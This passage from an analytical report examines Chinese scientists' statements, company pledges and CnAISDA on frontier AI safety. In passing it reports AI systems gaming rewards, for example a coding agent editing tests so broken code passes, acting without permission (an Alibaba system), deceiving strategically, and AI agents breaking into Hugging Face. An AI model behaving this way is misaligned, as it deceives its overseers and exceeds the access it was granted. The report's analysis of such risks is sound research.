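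Some newcomers were close to people who had already signed. Xu Wei, who signed in Shanghai, and He Tianxing, who signed there and in Venice, both work at the Tsinghua institute that Yao leads and at the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean. A professor has an obvious reason to sign a statement that his dean helped bring about, though both men may well share Yao's views on the merits. Even at the first meeting, two of the four Chinese signatories were conveners and a third, Zhang HongJiang, was a visiting professor at Zhang Ya-Qin's institute.

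The company signatories came from a few firms. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed in Beijing, and its chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed in Venice. ByteDance's head of research, Li Hang, signed in Beijing. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the start-up StepFun, signed in Shanghai, and Tian Tian, the chief executive of the AI security company RealAI, signed in both cities. The remaining signatory in this group, Edward Tian Suning, is an investor. Nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or MiniMax is on any of the four lists of signatories.

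Zhang Peng and Li Hang therefore endorsed a call for developers to invest at least a third of their AI research budgets in safety. There is no public sign that Zhipu or ByteDance spends close to that much. Either the two men signed as individuals who couldn't commit their companies, or they didn't take every line of the text literally. Either way, it is harder to know which parts of a statement a signatory meant to endorse.

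The most informative Chinese signatures may be those of Wei Kai and Hu Naying, who signed in Shanghai. Both work at CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, where Wei directs the AI institute. They probably wouldn't have signed a statement about AI systems undermining human control if the ministry strongly objected. This is evidence that the government tolerates the claim, but it doesn't show that the ministry has examined it.

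### The same people in other documents

Chinese experts have also contributed to two larger international projects, but many of the same people took part, so the projects aren't independent confirmation of the IDAIS signatories' views.

Bengio, who helped convene IDAIS, also chairs the international scientific report on AI safety. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin advised on it in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes contributions from Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed in Shanghai, and Elizabeth Seger, a British researcher who signed at Ditchley Park.

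In April 2025, a larger group of more than 100 experts from eleven countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for technical safety research, as reported in The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems*. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of the meeting, has a section on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. Xue Lan, again speaking for the Chinese side in the press, told Euronews (2025) that rival governments "don't want nuclear blow-ups in opposing countries", which is an argument for cooperating on safety whatever else the two countries disagree about.

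A second meeting followed in May 2026. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists contributors from Tsinghua, Fudan and Zhejiang universities, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, RealAI, Huawei and the payments company Ant Group. Huawei and Ant are not on any of the four IDAIS lists, so participation is wider here. But agreeing on what to research is a weaker commitment than agreeing that the risks are severe, because a contributor could think loss of control very unlikely and still want the risk measured.

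### How far the signatories represent Chinese researchers

The 25 people on the four lists would equal a quarter of 1% of China's AI researchers if there were only 10,000, which is surely too low. Several of the 25 aren't researchers. They are influential because they are senior, but the organisers chose whom to invite, so they may not be typical of researchers in China.

Only the first meeting, at Ditchley Park, has any record of people declining to sign. More than 20 scientists and governance experts attended, and Tsinghua AIR reports that only some of them signed. Nobody has said who declined or why. Zhou Bowen attended the Shanghai meeting, which his laboratory co-hosted, but isn't on the list of signatories. He has argued publicly for more safety research, so his absence from the list probably doesn't mean that he disagreed.

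Prominent Chinese scientists outside the group have taken both sides. Gao Wen of Peking University, who thinks human-level AI is far off, is not on any of the four lists. Nor is Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University who briefed the Communist Party's Politburo on AI in April 2025. But at a conference in Shanghai three months later, Zheng warned that AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond what humans can predict or control. Concordia AI noted that he had not previously spoken in public about frontier AI safety. His warning adds more evidence than another signature from Yao would, because it was much harder to predict.

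A good survey of AI researchers working in China would tell us more than any of these individuals, but nobody appears to have published one that asks a representative sample about extreme risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the closest substitute, a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues around the world. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was 10% among respondents who had graduated in Asia and 5% among those who had graduated in North America or Europe.

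There are problems with treating that result as strong evidence that Chinese researchers share the field's concern. "Asia" includes India, Japan and South Korea. An earlier survey in the same series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), classified people by the region where they studied as undergraduates, so a Tsinghua graduate at Google would count as Asian. Many of its Asian respondents were by then working or studying outside Asia.

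Answers to a separate question also cast some doubt on whether Asian researchers were really twice as worried about extinction. Asked about the overall effects of human-level AI, the Asian group gave a higher median probability to an "extremely good" outcome than the North American group (15% against 10%) and the same 5% to an "extremely bad" one. The safest conclusion is that researchers who studied in Asia don't seem less worried than others.

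The 2017 paper does give a separate figure for respondents who had studied in China. Their median forecast was that human-level AI was 28 years away, compared with 76 years for those who had studied in the United States. These forecasts were made well before ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of opinion now, but they don't suggest that Chinese researchers had always thought powerful AI was far off.

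More recent interviews suggest scepticism in China about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites a professor from China who said that people there don't believe in one and that Chinese AI companies "just want to use AI to make some money". Other participants who knew the Chinese research community also reported widespread doubt. The paper calls its international comparisons speculative because they rest on so little data. Someone who rejects an intelligence explosion can still worry about biological weapons, or even about loss of control by a slower route.

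In *Survey*, Corvino and Li (2024) questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University in April 2024. Eighty per cent agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and only 7.5% disagreed. Yet existential risk ranked third among their worries, behind surveillance and misinformation but ahead of inequality. So concern about existential risk isn't confined to a few senior professors, although these students attend the two universities where Chinese scientists are most likely to talk about it.

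Support for drastic action is weaker. Corvino and Li's *Survey* cites a poll of a Chinese sample by the Center for Long-term AI, which Zeng founded. Only 27.4% wanted to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but 90.81% thought that every large model used in social services should have to follow an ethics, safety and governance framework. The second proposal is much milder, so majority support for it is unsurprising.

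### Judgements more than findings

The five statements set out what the signatories think existing evidence and arguments show, and what governments and companies should do about it. None reports a new experiment. The interim international report describes the likelihood of extreme loss-of-control failures as highly contentious and adds that expert opinion "cannot replace research".

The Ditchley Park and Beijing statements rest mainly on argument. The Beijing text argues that a capable AI might seek power. Thirteen people in China found this convincing enough to sign, which is worth something, but it gives a reader who already knows the argument no further reason to believe it. The Shanghai signatories, however, pointed to examples and case studies of deceptive behaviour by existing systems.

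The London statement is the easiest to check, because its main forecast has a date. If, by about April 2027, groups with minimal resources still can't carry out attacks that used to require a state, the signatories will have been wrong, or at least early. The Ditchley text refers only to "the coming decades", so it can't be shown wrong in this way for a long time.

The signatories were much less confident in the field's methods. In Venice they wrote that "we have not yet developed the necessary science" to control advanced AI, and that testing gives only a coarse-grained understanding of a model. In London they judged current safeguards "far from adequate". They still thought better methods were possible, and in Beijing they suggested that research and good governance together could mitigate most of the risks. The Chinese signatories therefore endorsed the view that AI safety is not yet a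 mature science.

### What officials did after hearing from the scientists

On the second day of the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and to chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee of the AI company 01.ai, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. The organisers reported that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". Digital Watch's *Western and Chinese researchers identify 'red lines' to prevent AI existential risks* interpreted the officials' attendance as a sign of tacit government support. The Shanghai signatories held similar meetings in 2025.

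*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* quotes Zhang Ya-Qin as saying that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as a reference in forming policies and regulations. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, also credits the Ditchley and Beijing statements with informing later official negotiations. Zhang is in a good position to know, but he is also a founder of the IDAIS series, and his remark doesn't identify a policy that would have been different without it.

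The timing of official statements doesn't show whether the scientists influenced the Chinese government. Premier Li Qiang described human control over AI as a red line at Davos in January 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. That was three months after the Ditchley Park signatories had called for red lines, but two months before participants in the Beijing meeting drew any up, and a Chinese expert committee had already called for human control in 2021. In July 2024, four months after the Beijing meeting, China's main AI conference published a declaration that advocated preventing the use of AI for hacking and by terrorists. The scientists might have influenced that wording, but governments oppose terrorism without advice from computer scientists.

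Official accounts of private meetings are even less informative. During his visit to Shanghai in July 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who signed that month's statement, met a vice minister of science and technology and Chen Jining, the city's Party secretary and a Politburo member. Hinton's public speeches that week were largely about frontier risks such as loss of control, and Concordia AI thinks he probably raised them in private too. The official readouts mention balancing development with safety and keeping AI under human control, but don't specify which risks the participants discussed.

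## Safety pledges by Chinese companies and what followed

Chinese companies have signed two AI safety pledges. The British and South Korean governments announced the first, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and a Chinese industry alliance followed with its own in December. Joint statements don't oblige the scientists who sign them to do anything afterwards, but these pledges commit companies to particular steps, some of them in public and by a set date, so outsiders can check whether the companies took them.

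### What the Seoul commitments require

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which has eight clauses. A company has to assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them and, where appropriate, before and during training. It has to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them, and monitor how close its models come to them. It also has to set out in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. The company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold.

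The other clauses cover investment in these procedures, the staff responsible for them, public transparency and the role of outsiders in checking the company's work. By the next summit, held in France in February 2025, each signatory also had to publish a safety framework showing how it was meeting the commitments.

The text lets companies choose their own thresholds, judge for themselves whether a model has crossed one, and withhold commercially sensitive details. The commitments also cover only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a company a few months behind the leaders could argue that none of them apply to it yet.

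Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, had signed the IDAIS statement in Beijing two months earlier. The press release also quotes three other Chinese figures who welcomed the commitments: Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Brian Tse. All three have also signed IDAIS statements, so the pledge and the statements drew on the same group of Chinese supporters.

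Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the creators of the commitments approached several other Chinese companies before the summit, but cautions that those that didn't join weren't necessarily uninterested. Nobody has said which companies declined or why. Still, Zhipu's signature is a little more informative than it would have been if every company had signed.

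MLex (2025) reported that two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined on 7 February 2025, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists no later additions. Three of the 20 signatories are therefore Chinese. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and ByteDance have not signed.

### The Chinese version

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, announced the Chinese pledge, the AI Safety Commitments. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) led the effort, and 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek. Zhipu evidently signed too, since Singer counts only 16 of the 17 as new to such promises. Alibaba probably did as well, because it never signed the Seoul commitments, yet a panel that graded it in 2026 gave it some credit for signing safety commitments.

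Singer compared the two texts and found many of the same promises, sometimes in identical words.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | AIIA commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model do harm) | Internal and external, for severe and novel threats | Also promised, to identify severe threats |
| Transparency | Report what models can and can't do, and how the company is meeting the commitments | Report what models can and can't do, and their risks, to the government and the public |
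| Organisation | Assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Build organisational structures for the security of frontier systems |
| Research and public benefit | Study societal risks and help with global challenges | Study the risks of large models and help with global challenges |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights | Broader requirements for data and critical infrastructure |
| Open-source models | No separate clause | A specific line on safety measures |
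| Risk thresholds | Set them, explain them and monitor them | No equivalent focus |
| Crossing a threshold | Follow a plan made in advance and, in the extreme, stop | No equivalent focus |

Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, which is hard to doubt given the shared wording. The pledge is therefore poor evidence that Chinese companies arrived at these safeguards independently. In his view, China tends to launch a domestic version of an international idea before or alongside joining the international one. For example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration, the first AI summit's statement on AI risk, in November 2023.

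The changes are more informative than the similarities. The drafters took the Western list, added a line about open-source models, which China's best developers release, and left out the focus on thresholds. This kind of selective agreement does well on Barnett's test, because the drafters rejected part of the list. But they may have rejected it for reasons unrelated to the risks. Singer suggests that the government was trying to look welcoming to AI companies after its earlier crackdown on the technology industry, and red lines could have seemed too restrictive.

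The companies also had reasons to sign that don't depend on believing in severe risks. The AIIA works under the ministry's guidance, and China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes were based on recommendations its working groups made in 2019 and 2020 and on an earlier industry pledge. A company might sign to please the ministry or to have a say in the next set of rules. The 17 signatures should not be counted as 17 separate judgements, because a body so close to the regulators collected them together.

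### Who published a framework

The promise to publish a safety framework is the simplest to check because it had a deadline. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, has eleven frameworks published by Seoul signatories, including a draft from Elon Musk's company xAI. The list dates from some time after the February 2025 additions. It includes Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI among the companies that had not yet published a framework, along with Nvidia, the French company Mistral, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

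Nvidia published its framework later, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with one. At that point, twelve of the 17 signatories from outside China had a framework, and none of the three from China did. If nationality had made no difference, the chance of all three Chinese companies being among the eight without one would have been about 5%. MiniMax and 01.AI had little time to write a framework because they signed only days before the deadline, but Zhipu had nine months.

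It is unclear whether Zhipu later published its framework. In November 2025, a grading sheet from the Future of Life Institute (2025), an American non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, listed the framework as published, with implementation in progress. But the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, states that the company has no published framework. The earlier entry may have relied on what Zhipu told the institute, as the entries for Anthropic and xAI on the same sheet did. The existence of an internal document could explain the difference, but it wouldn't fulfil Zhipu's promise to publish.

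A Chinese company could write a framework without starting from a Western one. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, whose ties to Western organisations are discussed later, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It breaks each risk into three parts: the deployment environment, the source of the threat, and the capability that makes the harm possible. For example, a model that can find software flaws poses a greater risk if a criminal controls it, and a greater one still if it has access to live networks.

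The laboratory then applied the method to existing models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which covers seven areas of risk. Several, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and persuasion and manipulation, mostly concern misuse, but the framework also covers loss of control, including strategic deception and AI systems that carry out AI research without adequate control. Version 1.5 of the assessment (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) was published under the same title in February 2026, and Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, is one of its authors.

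At least one major Chinese institution has done the kind of analysis that the Seoul commitments ask of companies, and has kept it up to date. But by June 2026, Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published a framework of any kind, so none of them had publicly adopted this one.

### What companies did in 2026

A company can act on a risk without writing a framework, and in 2026 two Chinese developers apparently did, both over hacking.

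In August, Zhipu (by then trading as Z.ai) announced GLM-5.3. The model found vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache projects, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai usually publishes its models' weights, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that it delayed these because of the cybersecurity risk. Concordia AI called this a staged release. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs with a GLM model. It acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

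The signatories of the IDAIS London statement had asked in April for delays like this once a model's cyber abilities crossed a threshold. But Z.ai has no public threshold, so outsiders can't tell what triggered the delay or what should have ended it. The delay was also good publicity. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) reported the company's claim that GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cybersecurity benchmark, and holding back a model because it is too good at hacking tends to support such a claim.

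Moonshot went further in October with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed cyber-related material from the model's training data and simulated training tasks, while keeping general coding skills. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the curbs. Nobody outside Moonshot has verified the figures.

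If they are right, the curbs doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but it still succeeds about four times in five and is better at hacking than its predecessor. Moonshot's method has an advantage over training a model to refuse, because outsiders who download the weights can remove refusals. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* explains that the company instead limited what the model learned in the first place. Someone could presumably still retrain it on hacking data, but that takes more effort than removing refusals.

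Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That standard is relative, because whenever a competitor releases something more dangerous, the frontier moves and Moonshot can release a more capable model without violating it.

Moonshot's curbs have a commercial cost because they make its model less useful to defenders, who want models that can analyze attacks. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate, because the safeguards on leading American models stopped them from helping.

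Government pressure is another possible explanation. The week before Moonshot's announcement, China proposed banning the export of AI technology for generating malware and restricting the export of tools for finding vulnerabilities. Moonshot must have begun filtering its training data before the proposal appeared, although it may well have expected the rules.

The evidence on DeepSeek is thinner. In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter covered the company's work against reward hacking by AI agents, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a coding agent might edit the tests so that its broken program passes. Safety researchers study reward hacking because a more capable system that games its instructions could be dangerous. But customers don't want broken programs, so DeepSeek would have good reason to fix the problem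 even if it dismissed the risk of losing control of AI.

DeepSeek has also tested its models internally for frontier risks, according to a single unnamed source in Chow's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says*. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, however, found no sign of safety testing before the release of its V3.2 model. Both could be true, since Chow notes that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, don't announce the results of such evaluations. But tests that nobody outside the company can see provide little reassurance.

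ByteDance's new "safety" department is little evidence of AI safety work, because its reported duties are data work. TechNode reported that the department grew out of a data team the company set up in 2023. Its head, Wang Yinglei, used to oversee platform responsibility at TikTok, which might explain why "safety" is in the name.

### Outside grades

The Future of Life Institute's index is the most detailed outside comparison of Chinese and Western companies. Seven reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using public documents and a survey the institute sent to each company. Scores run from 0 to 4.3, and the table shows four of the six areas.

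| Company | Signed at Seoul or later | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Current harms | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | Yes | 0.88 | F | D- | C- | F | Yes |
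| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.87 | F | D- | C- | F | No |
| xAI | Yes | 0.65 | D- | D | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | No |
| Mistral | Yes | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | No |

Three American companies scored well above the rest. Among the others, neither nationality nor signing the Seoul commitments predicts scores well. Z.ai and Alibaba both scored higher than xAI and Mistral. Z.ai signed the commitments and Alibaba didn't, yet their scores differ by 0.01. Mistral, which signed at the start, came last.

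The reviewers credited Z.ai with being more open than its Chinese peers and with having some protection against risks from models it uses internally. They thought Alibaba's model did better than expected on safety benchmarks, and that the company was more open than others about its model's tendencies to misbehave. They also thought Alibaba had properly handled a reported incident in which one of its systems acted without permission.

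All three Chinese companies failed on plans for the most extreme risks. The index describes deferring entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity" for a developer of highly advanced AI. It also attributes Z.ai's and Alibaba's ratings largely to Chinese regulation, not to the companies' initiative. That is a fair point about motive, but model testing still counts when the law requires it.

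There are reasons to treat the grades cautiously. The reviewers mostly saw what companies had chosen to publish, and the institute admits this makes it hard to tell a secretive company from a careless one. Chinese companies deal with their regulators largely in private, so the method probably underrates them, even though the institute gave reviewers a guide to Chinese rules to reduce the problem. Answering the institute's own survey also counts towards the grade.

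The panel also overlaps with the people whose agreement is in question. Stuart Russell helped convene IDAIS, Zeng Yi signed three of its statements, and David Krueger initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk. They may be good judges of safety practice, but a high grade from them partly means a company does what the existing field recommends.

Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the 2026 survey. In an earlier round, published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it said it had released the same version of its flagship model that went through its final safety evaluations. OpenAI gave the same answer but added that it had run its evaluations on an earlier version and then confirmed the automated results on the final one. Z.ai's answer implies that it ran some evaluations but doesn't show what they covered, and the reviewers still gave the company an F for risk assessment a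 year later.

### Cheap promises and costly acts

Critics are largely right that companies risked little by signing the Chinese pledges. Zhipu promised to publish a framework by February 2025 but had none on record in June 2026, and the worst consequence seems to have been a bad grade. A company that privately thought the risks were nonsense could have signed too. Signatories of the AIIA pledge risked even less, because it lacks the emphasis on thresholds and stopping that would make it hard to keep.

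Western signatories don't do especially well on the same test. Most of the leading ones eventually kept their promise to publish. But the index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause on their own if they approached a red line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they explain why, but it has no exception for competition. A company that continued past its own threshold because a rival did would break its promise to stop.

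xAI is a useful warning against giving too much credit for publication. In November 2025 its framework was down as "substantially implemented", on the company's own account. By the following July, reviewers judged its thresholds "effectively non-binding". Across Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, the index describes stated commitments as "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". There is no good reason to read Chinese pledges more generously than that, or more harshly.

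Publishing safety commitments does let outsiders see when a company weakens them. The old version of Anthropic's pledge to pause was public, so people could tell when the company weakened it. If Zhipu had quietly dropped an internal threshold the same week, nobody outside the company would know.

In both China and the United States, a company's sacrifices are better evidence of its commitment to safety than its signature on a pledge. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Moonshot made its product worse at a task that some customers value, and Z.ai delayed releasing weights that developers were waiting for. Moonshot didn't sign the Seoul pledge, so the pledge can't explain its decision.

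These two Chinese decisions also support the field's claims about misuse more strongly than the pledges do. Moonshot's model had exploited vulnerabilities in the company's own test, and Z.ai could see what GLM-5.3 had found in the Linux kernel. Both companies therefore had direct evidence, independent of Western arguments, that AI could help hackers, and both gave something up in response. Regulation and publicity probably played a part as well, so it is hard to say how much the companies were acting on their own view of the danger.

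Neither decision was about loss of control. Alibaba's disclosure of its model's tendencies to misbehave was probably the closest Chinese companies came to making a sacrifice over that risk, since a company that thought the risk unimportant could easily have said nothing. Delaying a model would have been a much larger sacrifice.

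## The China AI Safety and Development Association and China's AI diplomacy

In November 2023, Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body to study the most capable models and the severe risks they might pose. China launched its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), fifteen months later. China had a reason to found such a body whatever its leaders thought of the risks, because the countries that had institutes were starting to meet without China. Even with government backing, CnAISDA's founding is therefore not necessarily a stronger endorsement than a company's signature on a pledge.

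### Left out of the first network

The British announcement came at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Britain had invited China despite fierce opposition, and a vice minister of science and technology led a delegation of Chinese academics, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). China signed the Bletchley Declaration, whose signatories acknowledged that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to support an "internationally inclusive network" of research on frontier AI safety.

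Chinese representatives attended the next summit, in Seoul, but China wasn't among the governments that agreed there to link their institutes. The resulting network had ten founding members, including Kenya and Singapore but not China. They first met in San Francisco in November 2024, and some Chinese experts joined parts of the meeting as individuals. China had no institute to send, and observers gave DigiChina several possible explanations for the country's absence: the organisers may have wanted only like-minded countries, the Chinese bureaucracy may have been slow, or officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited.

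Scholars did much of the lobbying for a Chinese AI safety institute. Singer and colleagues found no sign that China would create one until June 2024, when the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence held a panel on AI safety at its annual conference. Several Chinese panellists spoke warmly of the idea in reply to comments by Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute. So the idea came from abroad, and a leading figure in the Western field helped to promote it.

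Over the next few months, several groups seemed to be bidding for the role. New organisations opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, and in September he presented a slide at the United Nations that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The body that emerged has almost the same name in Chinese. Eight existing institutions joined it, so the government did not have to choose a single one. Neither Zeng's Beijing institute nor a similarly named group in Shanghai was on the list.

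CnAISDA made its debut on 11 February 2025, at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. The organisers summarised the speeches in *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, 2025). In their summary, only Tegmark and Duncan Cass-Beggs, who works for a Canadian think tank, raised the loss of control over AI. The Chinese speakers referred to risks more generally, and talked about legislation, technical standards and the uses of AI in farming and medicine. This difference may partly reflect what the organisers chose to record, since Andrew Yao, who spoke at the event, had been much blunter in Shanghai the year before.

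The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris went further than the speeches. It called for scientific agreement on red lines and for the means to curb the spread of dangerous models. The English version also called for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version called for early warning about such systems but didn't mention thresholds. The translator may have added the word, but the Chinese industry pledge of December 2024 also left out thresholds.

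### Eight members and no staff

The eight members are Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). CCID is a surprising member because it has little connection to AI, though like CAICT it sits under the industry ministry. It coordinates more than twenty bodies, including the semiconductor industry's association, and provides testing services to the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may handle administration, or may be there to advocate for development and balance the members who care about safety.

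CnAISDA launched without announcing a director. Its website listed ten experts without giving their roles. They included Yao, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Wei Kai of CAICT and Xu Wei of Tsinghua, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Fu Ying, the former vice minister of foreign affairs, became its main public voice, though her name wasn't on the site. At least six of these seven people have signed an IDAIS statement, so CnAISDA isn't a separate group of Chinese experts who reached the same view.

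The Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", whereas the English name puts safety first and calls the body an association. Singer and colleagues think the difference in order may be deliberate, emphasising safety to foreigners and development at home, where official policy gives the two equal weight. That is plausible, but the organisers' own English report of the Paris launch put "Development" first.

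Fu wrote that CnAISDA was "established with government support", and an official publicly confirmed this five months later, but nobody has said which ministry is responsible for it. The table compares CnAISDA with the British institute, using what was known in mid-2025.

| | UK AI Security Institute | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Form | New organisation inside government | Coalition of eight existing institutions |
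| Staff | More than 100, full-time | No dedicated staff known |
| Budget | £50 million a year | No separate budget known |
| Tests of frontier models | Runs its own | Leaves them to members |
| Research | Has its own programme | Leaves it to members |
| Place in the state | Part of the government | Official support, but no named parent ministry |
| Main job | Testing, research and work with other institutes | Speaking for China abroad and advising the government |

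CnAISDA also has no known power over Chinese developers. In 2025 its website was only in English, which would be odd for an organisation that meant to supervise Chinese companies. AI Frontiers published the same points about staff and money later that year, but the same people wrote both accounts, so the second isn't independent confirmation.

Comparing CnAISDA with the British institute is a little harsh. Canada and France also built their institutes as networks of existing organisations, and nobody treats this as proof of insincerity. CnAISDA is also closer to the British institute in subject matter than some democracies' institutes are. When France and India announced their institutes in January 2025, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control, while CnAISDA's founding document at least names existential risk.

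### What it has done and what its members have done

CnAISDA's first big event after Paris was a three-hour session on development and safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Concordia AI noted that no main forum or plenary at the conference had focused explicitly on safety before. At the session, Huo Fupeng, who directs an innovation centre at the national economic planning agency, said that several institutions had founded CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. CAICT has a role in testing and standards, so his view of the danger could affect what Chinese companies have to do.

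The session also produced a new version of the safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies had signed the previous December. The new text mentions preventing risks "in frontier fields", without defining them, and adds a promise to take part in international discussions. It no longer mentions AI agents or robots. Concordia AI described five new companies as joining the original 17, but AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek was missing from the second round. The pledge's website describes 43 practices for carrying it out, but too generally to show what any one company does.

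CAICT and its industry alliance drafted the pledge, collected the signatures and run the website, while CnAISDA provided the forum. CnAISDA again provided the forum a year later, when it held a closed evening workshop in Shanghai on frontier AI and critical infrastructure on 18 July 2026. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance describes the workshop in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). More than 70 people attended, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States and India and science officials from foreign embassies.

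Yao opened the workshop by naming three risks: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion" (presumably the weakening of people's thinking). The speakers then presented safety tests from Tsinghua, an assessment of national AI capabilities, and a model from the Shanghai AI Laboratory for grading how mature an organisation's safety work is. All of this was research by members, who would probably have done it without CnAISDA.

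The association's own known output in its first year and a half therefore consists of a founding document, a website and a series of meetings. A foreign institute that wants to talk to China about frontier AI now knows whom to contact, and Huo and Yu might not have spoken about these risks so publicly without the Shanghai session. But an institute like Britain's, with a hundred staff, would be much better evidence that the Chinese government takes the risks seriously.

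### From the United Nations to an organisation in Shanghai

China usually prefers to discuss the rules for AI at the United Nations. In October 2023, its foreign ministry published the Global AI Governance Initiative, which supported UN talks on an international body to govern AI. Xue Lan told the Paris audience that CnAISDA existed to help implement this initiative, so even its founders present it partly as a diplomatic tool.

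A longer Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in July 2025, at the same Shanghai conference as CnAISDA's session. Its 13 proposals included shared platforms for safety tests that different countries would accept, a global system for exchanging information about threats, and safety guidelines for open-source developers. Concordia AI liked the detail but doubted the plan would have much effect, since it didn't say who in the government would carry it out. At the opening ceremony, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, but almost nothing was known about it at the time.

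The proposal advanced quickly, and on 16 July 2026 representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai (*Agreement on global AI organization signed*, China Daily, 2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) says the founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Serbia, but no major Western democracy.

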